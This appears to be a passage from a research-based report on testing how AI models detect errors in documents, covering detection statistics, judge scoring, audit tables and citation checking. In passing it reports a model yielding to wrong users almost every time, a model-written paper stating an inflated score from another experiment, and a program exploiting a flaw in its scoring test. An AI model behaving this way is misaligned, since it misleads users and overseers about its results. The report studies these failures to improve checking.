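With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same 30% means the model really is worse at checking details. Asking it to report more would produce many more false alarms for each additional error it catches. The value of c also rises, from 0.40 to 1.08, even though the model is no more cautious about correct statements and still flags 5% of them. The formula measures c from the midpoint between wrong and correct statements, and that midpoint moves when the model finds them harder to tell apart.

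#### Evidence from models under user pressure

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how misleading a single rate can be. In the study, simulated users disagreed with seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. The researchers counted a hit when a model gave in to a user who was right and a false alarm when it gave in to one who was wrong.

Five of the models corrected their wrong answers at least 79% of the time under every type of pressure. But Llama 3.3 70B also abandoned 96% to 100% of its right answers, so it gave in to nearly everyone, whether they were right or wrong. The two GPT-6 models accepted fewer valid corrections but were the best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8.

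The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if the evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving in to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. Measuring only the first rate would have made the instruction look much more successful than it was. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction raised the threshold for changing an answer under every type of pressure without improving sensitivity.

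An instruction to report every small problem could raise both a checker's detection rate and its false alarms. The study doesn't show that this happens, since answering a user and checking a document are different tasks. The study's two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty, a problem that matched placement is meant to avoid.

In a task closer to document checking, the false alarm rate changed while the detection rate stayed nearly constant. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how another model had supposedly verified them. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however detailed the account was. But the most affected model rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate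 one, a change that the detection rate alone would not have shown.

#### Limits of the formulas

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. At 0.2%, a model flags one correct statement in 500, so a few clean pages won't show whether the rate is 0.2% or zero. A rate of exactly zero also makes d′ infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses to study whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds half a case to the count and one to the total:

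F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (correct statements + 1)

Suppose a model finds 30 of 100 errors and raises no false alarms. With H corrected in the same way, its d′ is 2.06 if the test has 100 correct statements and 2.77 if it has 1,000. The difference comes only from the number of correct statements, so the tester should use similar numbers of correct central and peripheral statements and always report H and F alongside d′.

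The formulas also assume that the model's evidence varies as much for wrong statements as for correct ones. Cacioli (2026) tested this on three small models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. The evidence was the probability each model gave to its own answers to factual questions, and the assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Equal variation gives a slope of 1 on a graph of z(H) against z(F), but the slopes for two of the models were mostly around 0.6.

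This could change the conclusion from the worked example. With a slope of 0.6, raising the false-alarm rate for details from 0.2% to 5% would bring detection to about 59%, not 76%. Much of the gap would then remain at the same false-alarm rate. Cacioli's models were judging their own answers, so their slopes may not apply to document checking.

A tester can avoid the assumption by having the model rate how likely each statement is to be wrong. The tester can then count detections and false alarms at several cut-offs and compare how often the model detects central and peripheral errors at the same false-alarm rate. However, rating makes the model consider every statement, which an ordinary request for errors does not. The tester should therefore use ratings in addition to the ordinary request, which shows what a user would get.

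### How many errors the test needs

A gap between two detection rates can easily be chance in a small test. To distinguish rates of 80% and 60%, the number of independent errors in each group has to be about

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.7. The answer is 82 per group. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true rates are 80% and 60%.

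With 45 errors per group, about as many as Zubeldia and colleagues had for each kind of error in each field, the chance would be only about 55%. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take 294 errors per group. These numbers are for one comparison, so a tester who wants separate results for names, numbers, dates and citations needs that many errors of each kind.

Errors in the same document aren't fully independent, because a model that handles one badly may handle the others badly too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard adjustment:

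design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of errors per document, and ρ measures how similar results within a document are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four errors per document and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. If each document contributes errors to only one group, the 82 becomes about 132. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections become unreliable with fewer than about 50 documents or other clusters.

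Treating test items about the same passage as independent can make a result seem far more certain than it is. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that its standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

Comparing results within matched pairs removes much of the variation between facts, because an obscure fact is hard to check in both placements. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.3, about 58 pairs are enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. That correlation is a guess until the tester has run a small trial. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can estimate the power of a paired test by simulation.

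Running each copy several times helps less, because it adds no new facts to the test. In an example by Miller where the questions vary widely in difficulty, four runs per question halve the variance of the average score, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

### Scoring the reports

With hundreds of reports to read, most testers use another model as the judge. The easiest mistake is to count a vague criticism as a detection. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, 60.6% of the reviews mentioned the figure that contradicted the paper, but the judges accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. In a matched comparison, the reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and a similar figure with no known flaw 53.6% of the time. Mentioning the flawed figure was therefore almost no evidence that the model had noticed the problem.

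A lenient judge could inflate the detection rate for central errors more than for peripheral ones. Reviewers often write that a conclusion "needs more support", which the judge could count as finding an error in the conclusion, but they rarely make such vague remarks about a detail like a hospital's name.

Alharbi required a review to identify where the error was and what was wrong, and the judge had to quote the relevant words. For "Southgate", the review would have to state that the trial didn't take place there or that the name conflicts with another sentence. The tester should also give the judge some reviews of clean copies and ask whether those reviews identify the planted error. Every "yes" is a mistake, and a high rate of these mistakes shows that the judge is accepting general criticism.

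A checker can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models on designs for computer chips, notes that a reviewer who rejects most designs will "catch" most faulty ones. Its judges therefore labelled each explanation as spurious, vague or grounded in the real defect. The judges favoured explanations by models from their own company by up to 9 points, so a judge from the same company as the checker is a poor choice.

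#### When the judge makes mistakes

If a judge misses the same share of detections in both placements, the gap will look somewhat smaller than it is. Unequal mistakes are worse because they can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a model finds 60% of the errors in both groups, but the judge recognises 90% of the central detections and only 70% of the peripheral ones, perhaps because a wrong name gets half a line at the end of a report. The measured rates will be 54% and 42%, a difference of 12 points.

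Matched placement makes it easier to keep the judge from learning whether the fact was central, because the judge needs only the original sentence, the altered sentence and the checker's report, not the rest of the document. The report may still reveal this.

People should then score a random sample of reports from every combination of placement and kind, including reports in which the judge found no detection. A single overall agreement figure isn't enough. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which experts had confirmed a scoring method for the structure and content of literature surveys but not for their citations, and agreement on structure and content doesn't establish accuracy on citations. This check is needed even when the judges' rules sound strict. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, two of the researchers examined 19 reviews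 that the judges had accepted as identifying the contradiction, and both agreed with the judges on only ten.

Clean copies also need a human check, since published documents contain real mistakes. Son and colleagues counted every reported problem that wasn't on their list as false. They thought it very unlikely that models were finding genuine unlisted errors, but any such finds would have lowered the models' precision. If the tester built the briefs into real reports, someone has to check any statements flagged in the surrounding pages before counting them as false alarms.

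#### Partial credit

Some reports fall between a detection and a miss. A model might write "check the hospital's name" without saying it is wrong, or "I could not verify where the trial took place". The first remark could be useful to an editor, but the second is of little use if the model writes the same about Northfield in the clean copy.

Graders should record what the report contains before deciding what counts as a detection. One workable scale gives 0 for no mention, 1 for questioning the right fact, 2 for stating that it is wrong and why, and 3 for also giving the correct fact. The main analysis can count scores of 2 and above as detections, and a second analysis can also count 1. Each analysis must apply the same cut-off to correct statements in the clean copies. Otherwise, a cautious model will get credit for its doubts without being penalized for false alarms.

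Basta and colleagues made a similar check for models that only partly agreed with a user. When they counted partial agreement as giving in, d′ changed by at most 0.09, so their conclusions didn't depend on that choice. If the gap between central and peripheral errors appears only under the lenient scoring rule, it is probably because vague comments about main findings count as detections.

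## Auditing a document so that small facts are also checked

An auditor with a report to check this week can't wait for a test that explains why models miss small errors. But the auditor can organise the work so that every small fact gets its own check, whatever the cause of the misses:

1. List every checkable statement before judging any of them.
2. Sort the list by route, meaning the evidence that could settle each statement, and not by importance.
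3. Make separate passes for arithmetic, internal consistency, names and dates, and citations.
4. Use ordinary software wherever a fixed rule can settle the question.
5. Open the source for every statement that depends on one.
6. Record a verdict and the evidence for each item, with "not checked" as an allowed answer.
7. Give the items that remain unsettled to a person.
8. Sort the problems by importance at the end.

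The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, some about medical notes or court filings. Nobody seems to have tested the steps together.

### Listing before judging

An open request for errors leaves the model to select which statements to check, and its report doesn't show which ones it skipped. If the model instead fills in a list with a row for each fact, including small ones such as a hospital's name, any fact it skips leaves an empty row that is easy to see.

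Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared open questions with lists. Their models checked notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Each complete note had a flawed twin, and the researchers measured how often a model rated the twin lower, where guessing would give 50%. These are the results for 131 twins that lacked one fact from the consultation:

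| What the model had to do | Flawed note rated lower |
|---|---|
| Give the note one overall score | 57% |
| Give one overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 63% |
| Decide for each listed fact whether the note contains it | 79% |

The list alone accounted for about a third of the gain. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact, so it isn't enough to list the facts in the prompt and ask for a general opinion.

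This supports using lists to find missing facts, but not wrong ones. On notes with something added or altered, a similar list-based system rated the flawed version lower only 66% of the time, compared with 94% for the best of the simpler designs. The list came from the transcript, so it had no row for a made-up statement in the note. An auditor looking for wrong statements has to draw the list from the document being checked.

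The list of claims can also be incomplete. *Peerify* (2026), a test of claims in peer reviews, found that a small model extracted claims with an F1 score of 71%, against 90% and 92% for two stronger models, mostly because it left more claims out. *DEER* (2025), a test for AI-written research reports, extracts claims in batches so that the model doesn't miss those in the middle of a long text. Even so, it checks only about 91% of the verifiable claims. At that rate, about 45 of the 500 statements in a long report would go unchecked. A short program can catch many such gaps by checking that every number, year, capitalised name and reference in the document appears in the list.

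Splitting the text too finely can change its meaning. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, keeps sentences whole for this reason. For example, "20% of patients were back in hospital" doesn't specify which patients without "with ordinary care", and a checker could compare it with the wrong figure in the trial's report. Each row should therefore include the full sentence.

### Sorting by route

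Checking only the important statements saves time but can miss errors in the rest. The citation checker that Zubeldia and colleagues built works this way, and most of the errors it missed were in sentences it had never selected for checking.

Models also disagree about what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two models rate the importance of the same details without written criteria, agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with written criteria. If auditors used a model's importance ratings to choose which statements to check, the errors they missed would depend partly on which model they used.

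Routes for checking claims are easier to agree on, and they show what the checker needs. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) used them in *ScientistOne* to audit AI systems that write research papers. They looked up references in academic databases and reran the programs behind the reported scores. One paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The model that wrote the paper had taken the higher number from a different version of the experiment. Someone reading only the paper would have had little chance of discovering this.

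For their own system, Meng and colleagues also used a program to compare 639 numerical claims with the experiment logs. It matched 627. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in the name of a computer chip, which the program had compared with an unrelated line. At most four were real mismatches. A program like this is cheap to run and consistent, but a person still has to check what it flags.

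Other checks need no language model. A program can recalculate a percentage, find two different years given for the same event, or test whether a web link works. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) checks whether links work with a plain web request and uses models only to judge whether a source is relevant and supports the claim.

The evidence for separate passes is weaker. An instruction to compare abstracts with results nearly doubled the detection rate in Alharbi's test, and detailed instructions helped models find citation errors in machine learning. But both used longer prompts for a single review, so they support naming the checks more than separating them. Separate passes can also miss mismatches between facts. The hospital and the 15% could each be right, but the 15% could come from another hospital's trial. For the consistency pass, the auditor should therefore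 group all statements about the same trial, person or quantity and compare them side by side.

### Evidence for every verdict

Four verdicts are enough for most statements: correct, wrong, unclear and not checked. "Unclear" applies only when the checker looked and the evidence didn't settle the matter.

Legal citations show why the last two are necessary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in excerpts from US court filings. GPT-5 found 58% of them from memory and 84% when it could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Of the errors it still missed, 37% were in citations it hadn't finished checking when it reached its limit of 30 steps. Another 31% came from lapses such as stopping early or skipping part of a citation. If an audit listed only the problems it found, all of these citations would appear to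 have passed.

A failed search can also make a correct citation look wrong. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 reported 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through different sources and left 33 unresolved, which was the right verdict when it could neither confirm nor refute a citation.

The evidence should be either an exact quotation from the source, with its location, or the calculation. Models can invent quotations, so a program should confirm that each one appears at the stated location. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) checked every quotation its tools reported for this reason. It also cites earlier work showing that a model can attach a well-formed citation to a statement that came from somewhere else. A genuine quotation may still be irrelevant, so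 a reader needs to check its relevance.

The instructions should require the checker to open the source, because a model may not do so when it is only allowed to. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did. After finding a source, the checker also needs to search or read it. In the legal test, GPT-5 used 39% of its actions to search or read opinions it had already found, compared with 19% for the weakest model, Qwen3-8B.

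Requiring sources doesn't remove false alarms. When GPT-5 used its search tools, only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. For Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the figure was 76%, but it missed 37% of the errors.

People check the remaining items better when they can see the evidence. Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, asked people to find errors in AI-written summaries of news articles. They found 62% of the wrong words without help and 79% when a tool marked suspected errors and linked each sentence to the relevant part of the article. In a separate evaluation, the tool alone found about 40%, so the people weren't simply accepting its suggestions. They could still become less careful with sentences that a tool leaves unmarked, so they should receive the unclear and unchecked items as well as the suspected errors.

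### Three questions about a citation

"The citation is correct" can mean that the source exists, that its details are cited correctly, or that it supports the sentence. A citation of Okafor's paper could pass the first two checks and fail the third.

#### Existence and details

Li, Lin and Ma built CiteTracer to answer the first two questions (*Source or It Didn't Happen*, 2026). It splits a reference into fields, such as title, authors and year. It then looks for the work among references it has already verified, at any link in the reference, in eight academic databases and finally on the open web. Fixed rules compare the fields. In the main test, these rules settled 62% of the references without a model, and models judged most of the rest. The verdict is real, hallucinated or, when the evidence can't settle it, "potential".

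The main test had 2,450 synthetic references, made from genuine ones in computer science. Of these, 1,023 were correct, 1,156 had an error in a single field, and 271 belonged in the "potential" class. The table shows how often each system identified the wrong field:

| Wrong field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90.5% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Authors | 88.9% | 54.5% | 99.0% |
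| Journal or conference | 92.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Year | 98.5% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| DOI or other identifier | 98.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Pages, volume, publisher or place | 94.0% | 89.8% | 100% |

CiteTracer classified 97.6% of the references correctly and accepted only two of the 1,156 wrong ones. It flagged every reference with a wrong year, but in nine of those cases it attributed the error to another field.

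Most of these errors are very peripheral, and GPT-5.5 found the great majority of them too. Models can evidently catch small errors when the task is to check each field of a reference. This result can't be compared directly with the much lower detection rates for wrong citations in papers, because those errors were in how a sentence described a source.

CiteTracer wrongly flagged 34 of the 1,023 correct references as hallucinated, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. But when the systems read the references from a PDF, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015, compared with 50 for GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues say someone should check flagged references by hand before an editor acts on them.

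CiteTracer's biggest lead was in the "potential" class, where it recognised all 271 references and GPT-5.5 recognised 78. The test's design explains part of that lead, because the correct answer depended on what was in the databases that CiteTracer searches. In 180 of these references, the researchers had invented a detail, such as a volume number, that none of those databases recorded. GPT-5.5 usually called these references hallucinated, which counted as a mistake even though the detail was made up.

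Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected for such citations. It labelled 929 of them (97.1%) hallucinated and the other 28 "potential". With no genuine references in the set, this test can't measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags one. The fabricated references were also easier to catch than a genuine reference with one wrong year, since CiteTracer found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in each one it detected.

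#### An audit with no planted errors

Even a large audit can't measure how many errors it missed unless some errors are already known. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (Janse van Rensburg, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 1,212 references from 24 published papers against several databases. The title, authors, year and journal all had to match, and the checker had to document every failed search. The system verified 91.7% of the references. It found a retracted article, a DOI that led to an unrelated cancer paper, and a source listed with the wrong journal and year.

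These are useful finds, but the study can't support the paper's further claim that the system identified all major problems "without missing critical problems". Nobody had planted errors in the references, and people checked only a sample of the results, so the reported figures could be the same even if the system had accepted ten fabricated references.

The rest of the reporting is also vague. At a verification rate of 91.7%, about 100 references were unverified, but the listed problems add up to at most 30. The others may have been correct references that were missing from the databases. The paper gives several counts as ranges, such as 8 to 12 wrong years, although a finished audit should have exact numbers.

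The system checked a thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, or about six seconds per reference. Someone who wants to use such a system could first alter 50 references in a copy of the document and count how many of the errors it finds.

#### Support for the sentence

The 2025 protocol relied on abstracts, so it could miss a subtle misrepresentation of a source, and CiteTracer doesn't address support at all. The legal test included all three questions. These are the detection rates for two systems that could look up cases:

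| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| A quotation has the wrong words | 95% | 72% |
| The case doesn't support the statement | 83% | 66% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |

Both systems were better at confirming that a case exists than at judging what it supports. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) likewise found that judging support remains difficult even when the checker already has the right legal source. The rates for page numbers were low partly because about a fifth of the opinions the tested systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

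An auditor should therefore give each citation three rows. "Citations checked" could otherwise mean only that a program found the titles in a database.

### Combining checkers

Different models miss different errors, so a second checker can find some of what the first one missed. In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, the best single system found 71 of 100 errors. The general-purpose models together found 91, and all the systems together found 93.

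| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine (commercial) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | by subscription |

Litvak's full table lists nine runs of general-purpose models, which together cost about $1.91 per paper. Pooling their results caught 20 errors beyond the 71 that GPT-5.5 found, so each additional error cost roughly 80 cents to find. Refine cost $8.77 per error found, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did.

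Reading the output is the larger burden. The nine runs produced 3,211 comments, or about 320 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many comments were wrong. Some probably described real problems in the original papers.

#### Why repeated runs added little

Litvak also ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the extra runs found no further errors. If a model lacks a fact or tends to skip a type of statement, it will probably miss the same errors on the next run.

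*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on a different task, estimating quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. After dividing by the design effect, the same adjustment that testers make for errors in one document, thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models as about 1.7. These were small models, and detecting errors isn't the same as estimating quantities, so only the direction of the difference is likely to carry over.

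Repeating a review with the same model can help. In the test by Teo and colleagues, four reviews found more contradictions than one, perhaps because each concentrated on a few points. But a second model from another company is usually a better use of the money. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their mistakes. Accurate models also share more of their mistakes, so combining models may help less as they improve.

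#### Pooling instead of voting

A majority vote can discard a correct report. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. In an audit by Meng and colleagues, two of five model judges noticed that a program had exploited a flaw in its scoring test, but the violation didn't count because the audit required a majority.

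An auditor who has the document and its sources can settle a problem that only one checker reports by opening the source, whereas nothing in an exam question shows which of the 15 models to believe. The auditor should merge all the reports, remove duplicates and check each remaining problem once.

### Statements that should be there

The seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all deletions. A list of statements taken from the document can't help find these, because the deleted statements won't be on it.

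Fox and colleagues found the same weakness when models checked notes using open questions. Their eight simplest designs rated notes with added or altered content below the complete version 79% to 94% of the time, but did so only 50% to 63% of the time for notes with a missing fact. Asking eight times instead of once raised the rate for missing facts by about four points on average. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test in which models look for deleted text, putting placeholders in the gaps substantially improved detection, but an auditor can't insert placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

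What the auditor can do is write a second list, of things that a document of this kind should contain, and ask for a verdict of "present" or "missing" on each. To find missing attributions, the list might include these questions:

- Does every figure from outside the document have a source?
- Does every study have an author, a year and a full reference?
- Does every quotation have a page or section number?
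- Does a research paper state whether it reports all its measures and exclusions?

The last question targets one of the seven deletions. Litvak didn't try such a checklist, so it is uncertain how many of the seven it would have exposed. In the test by Fox and colleagues, systems that first listed the facts and then looked for each one did better than those asked open questions, but the best still flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact. They almost never detected a deletion when the same fact remained elsewhere in the note. A missing attribution might escape detection in the same way if a study has a full reference in one chapter and none in another. The checklist question should therefore apply to each figure or study separately, not to the document as a whole.

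### The hospital brief as an audit table

Suppose a copy of the hospital brief has three errors: the reduction of "a third", "Southgate" and the citation of Okafor. The auditor has the trial's published report and Okafor's paper. Like the trial itself, the evidence in this table is invented:

| Item | Route | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial took place in 2021 | Trial report | It gives the same year | Correct |
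| Dr Helen Marsh ran the trial | Trial report | It names Marsh as the lead researcher | Correct |
| It took place at Southgate General Hospital | Trial report | It names Northfield | Wrong |
| 20% with ordinary care were back within thirty days | Trial report | The results table has 20% | Correct |
| 15% of those who got the calls were back | Trial report | The results table has 15% | Correct |
| The reduction is a third | Arithmetic | (20 − 15) / 20 = 25% | Wrong |
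| The calls began in the first week | Trial report | It doesn't mention when they began | Unclear |
| Many patients soon stop taking their tablets | Medical literature | Nobody searched | Not checked |
| Okafor's paper exists | Database | There is one matching record | Correct |
| The details of Okafor's paper are right | Database | The brief has only a surname to compare | Unclear |
| Okafor showed that patients stop taking their tablets | Okafor's paper | It is about missed appointments | Wrong |
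| The last sentence has the right year | Another passage | The first sentence also has 2021 | Correct |
| The results justify calls for every heart-failure patient | A person's judgement | The evidence is one trial at one hospital | Unclear |
| The brief has a reference for the trial | Checklist | There isn't one | Missing |
| The brief has a full reference for Okafor's paper | Checklist | It has no title or year | Missing |

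The statement about tablets has its own row so that a model that believes it doesn't approve the citation as well.

The arithmetic row also depends on the two rates above it. The trial report confirms both, so the mistake is in "a third".

### Importance at the end

Fifteen rows is a lot for a five-sentence text, and most of them contain no problem. For a long report, a complete list takes longer to read and produces more false alarms. If 490 of the report's 500 statements are correct and a checker wrongly flags 5% of those, it will raise about 25 false alarms. Even if it also finds eight of the ten real errors, about three-quarters of its flags will be false alarms.

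Fox and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. One of their systems checked each note for about 62 facts from the consultation and flagged the note if any was missing or incomplete. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a normal medical note leaves out many small facts.

Results were better with a system that also checked every fact but flagged a note only if a fact graded critical was missing. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes and caught 24.6% of notes with a missing fact. When the rule also covered less serious facts, the system caught 59.0% of the notes with a missing fact but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

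The stricter rule suits a clinic that can't reread every note, but it lets small errors through again, which is a problem for anyone who also cares about small facts. An audit can avoid this by ranking problems by importance and deleting none. The first page would list the problems that could change the conclusion, and an appendix would list the wrong names, dates and references, with the evidence for each. The ranking matters because minor mistakes easily bury serious ones. In the published papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked, minor mistakes outnumbered substantive ones by about two to one.

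Sorting at the end also lets the auditor reorder the same table for different readers without checking anything again. A manager deciding whether to offer the calls needs to see the wrong reduction first and "Southgate" near the bottom, while someone choosing a site for the training centre needs "Southgate" at the top. If the first sort had removed the hospital's name, the auditor would have to go back and check it.

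Several small errors together may also point to a large one. A single wrong year in a reference is probably a slip, but a wrong year, a wrong author and an identifier that doesn't resolve suggest that the work doesn't exist. A checker that skips small details would miss this.

An auditor who doesn't have time to check everything can take a random sample from each route and mark the rest "not checked". The sample gives a rough error rate for names, dates and citations. Checking only the statements that seem important would not show how often the others are wrong.

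## What it means when a model reports no errors

A model that reports no errors may have checked some kinds of fact well and others badly. Suppose that 5% of the numbers in a long report are wrong, and 5% of the citations. The model finds 80% of the wrong numbers and 20% of the wrong citations, close to GPT-5.5's rates in astrophysics papers. It also flags 1% of the correct items by mistake. With 2,000 items of each kind, the counts would be:

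| | Numbers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong items the model doesn't flag | 20 | 80 |
| Correct items the model doesn't flag | 1,881 | 1,881 |
| Share of unflagged items that are wrong | 20 / 1,901 ≈ 1.1% | 80 / 1,961 ≈ 4.1% |

Before the check, any item had a 5% chance of being wrong. The check lowers that to about 1.1% for an unflagged number, but only to 4.1% for an unflagged citation. If the model flags no errors in the citations, the reader has learned almost nothing about whether they are correct.

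For other rates, the formula is

share wrong = e(1 − H) / [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)(1 − F)]

where e is the share of items that were wrong to begin with, H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The starting share matters a great deal. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical writing are wrong, and at that rate an unflagged citation would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

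Small risks also add up over a document. If the 5% error rate holds and errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that at least one of 40 unflagged numbers is wrong. For 40 unflagged citations the chance is 81%, compared with 87% for 40 unchecked ones.

A reader who doesn't know the starting share can still work out how many errors the model could have missed. If a document has *k* errors of one kind, the chance that the model misses all of them is (1 − H)<sup>*k*</sup>. It would miss both of two wrong numbers only 4% of the time, so a clean result makes more than one wrong number unlikely. But it would miss all of 13 wrong citations 5.5% of the time, so the same result can't rule out a dozen.

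Finding some errors doesn't show that a checker has found the others. In a test by Zubeldia and colleagues, whether a system detected one planted error in a paper hardly predicted whether it would detect another in the same paper. They warn that uneven detection could create false confidence if such tools are widely used.

### One detection rate for all errors

A single overall rate hides this unevenness. Suppose a document has two central and eight peripheral errors, and the checker finds 85% of the first group and 25% of the second. On average:

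| | Errors | Detection rate | Found | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 2 | 85% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Peripheral | 8 | 25% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Together | 10 | 37% | 3.7 | 6.3 |

About 95% of the remaining errors are peripheral. Someone who knew only the overall detection rate of 37% would expect 1.3 central errors to remain, four times the actual number, and would underestimate how many names and dates are still wrong.

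The 37% also applies only to this mix of errors. On a test with equal numbers of central and peripheral errors, the same checker would catch 55%, and a reader who applied that rate to this document would expect 4.5 remaining errors instead of 6.3. Real documents can have a very different mix from a test. For example, about a third of Nikkei's corrections were for wrong names.

The list of reported errors is also misleading because it overrepresents central errors. They make up nearly half of the errors this checker finds but only a fifth of the errors in the document.

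One remedy is to scale up the count for each kind of error separately. Litvak suggests this for estimating which errors are common in published papers. If systems catch only 10% of some type, the estimate is ten times the number they found. In the example, two peripheral errors found at a rate of 25% would correctly suggest eight. Litvak notes that the method fails for errors that no system can catch, such as the seven deletions in the psychology papers. It also doesn't help with a report that lists no errors, because the estimate is then zero whatever the detection rate.

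An average catch rate becomes even more misleading when someone checks a document repeatedly, because the easy errors are caught first. In one example from Tierney's *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (1983), a reading catches 90% of errors on average, but some errors are harder to see than others. After four readings, the document has 22 times as many errors left as it would if every reading caught 90% of the remaining errors. Tierney advised sorting errors into categories of similar difficulty and counting each category separately.

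### Estimating what two checkers missed

An auditor can estimate how many errors remain, without planting any, by comparing what two checkers found. The larger the share of errors that both found, the fewer probably remain.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the mathematician George Pólya's version of this argument from 1975. Let N be the unknown number of errors. The first checker finds each error with probability p and the second with probability q, so they find about a = pN and b = qN errors. If they work independently, both find about m = pqN of the same errors. Then

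ab / m = (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N

Suppose one checker finds a = 30 errors, the other finds b = 24, and m = 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors. The two lists together have 36, so both checkers missed about four. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a formula for the missed errors alone, (a − m)(b − m) / m, which also comes to four.

A small change in the overlap between the two checkers can greatly change the estimate of missed errors. With 15 shared errors instead of 18, it rises from four to nine. The auditor also has to remove false alarms before making the estimate, because two checkers seldom raise the same ones, and unshared reports inflate the total.

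#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose a document has 50 wrong numbers and 50 wrong citations, and two checkers each independently find 80% of the wrong numbers and 20% of the wrong citations. Each finds 50 errors. They share 32 numbers and 2 citations, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors instead of 100. By that estimate, both checkers missed the same seven or eight errors, but they actually missed 34.

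The checkers agree so often because both find the easy errors, and this agreement makes the formula underestimate how many errors remain. Separate estimates avoid this problem here, since 40 × 40 / 32 and 10 × 10 / 2 both give the correct 50. But an overlap of two citations is too small to rely on, because one more shared citation would lower the second estimate to 33.

The published results from Zubeldia and colleagues can be used to check the formula on real systems, because the number of planted errors is known. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code with the detailed instructions found 108. The correlation between their results implies that both found about 87 of the same errors. The formula then estimates a total of 155 errors, including nine that neither system found. The actual number that neither found was about 31.

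The estimates are again much better when made separately for each kind of error. The two systems found 21 and 12 citation errors, with 6 in common, which gives an estimate of 42. They found 36 and 41 numerical errors, with 33 in common, which gives an estimate of 45. The true number was 45 for each kind. These are favourable cases, since Skepthical reads the cited papers and Claude Code doesn't, and their results for these two kinds of error were almost unrelated. Two ordinary models would probably miss more of the same errors.

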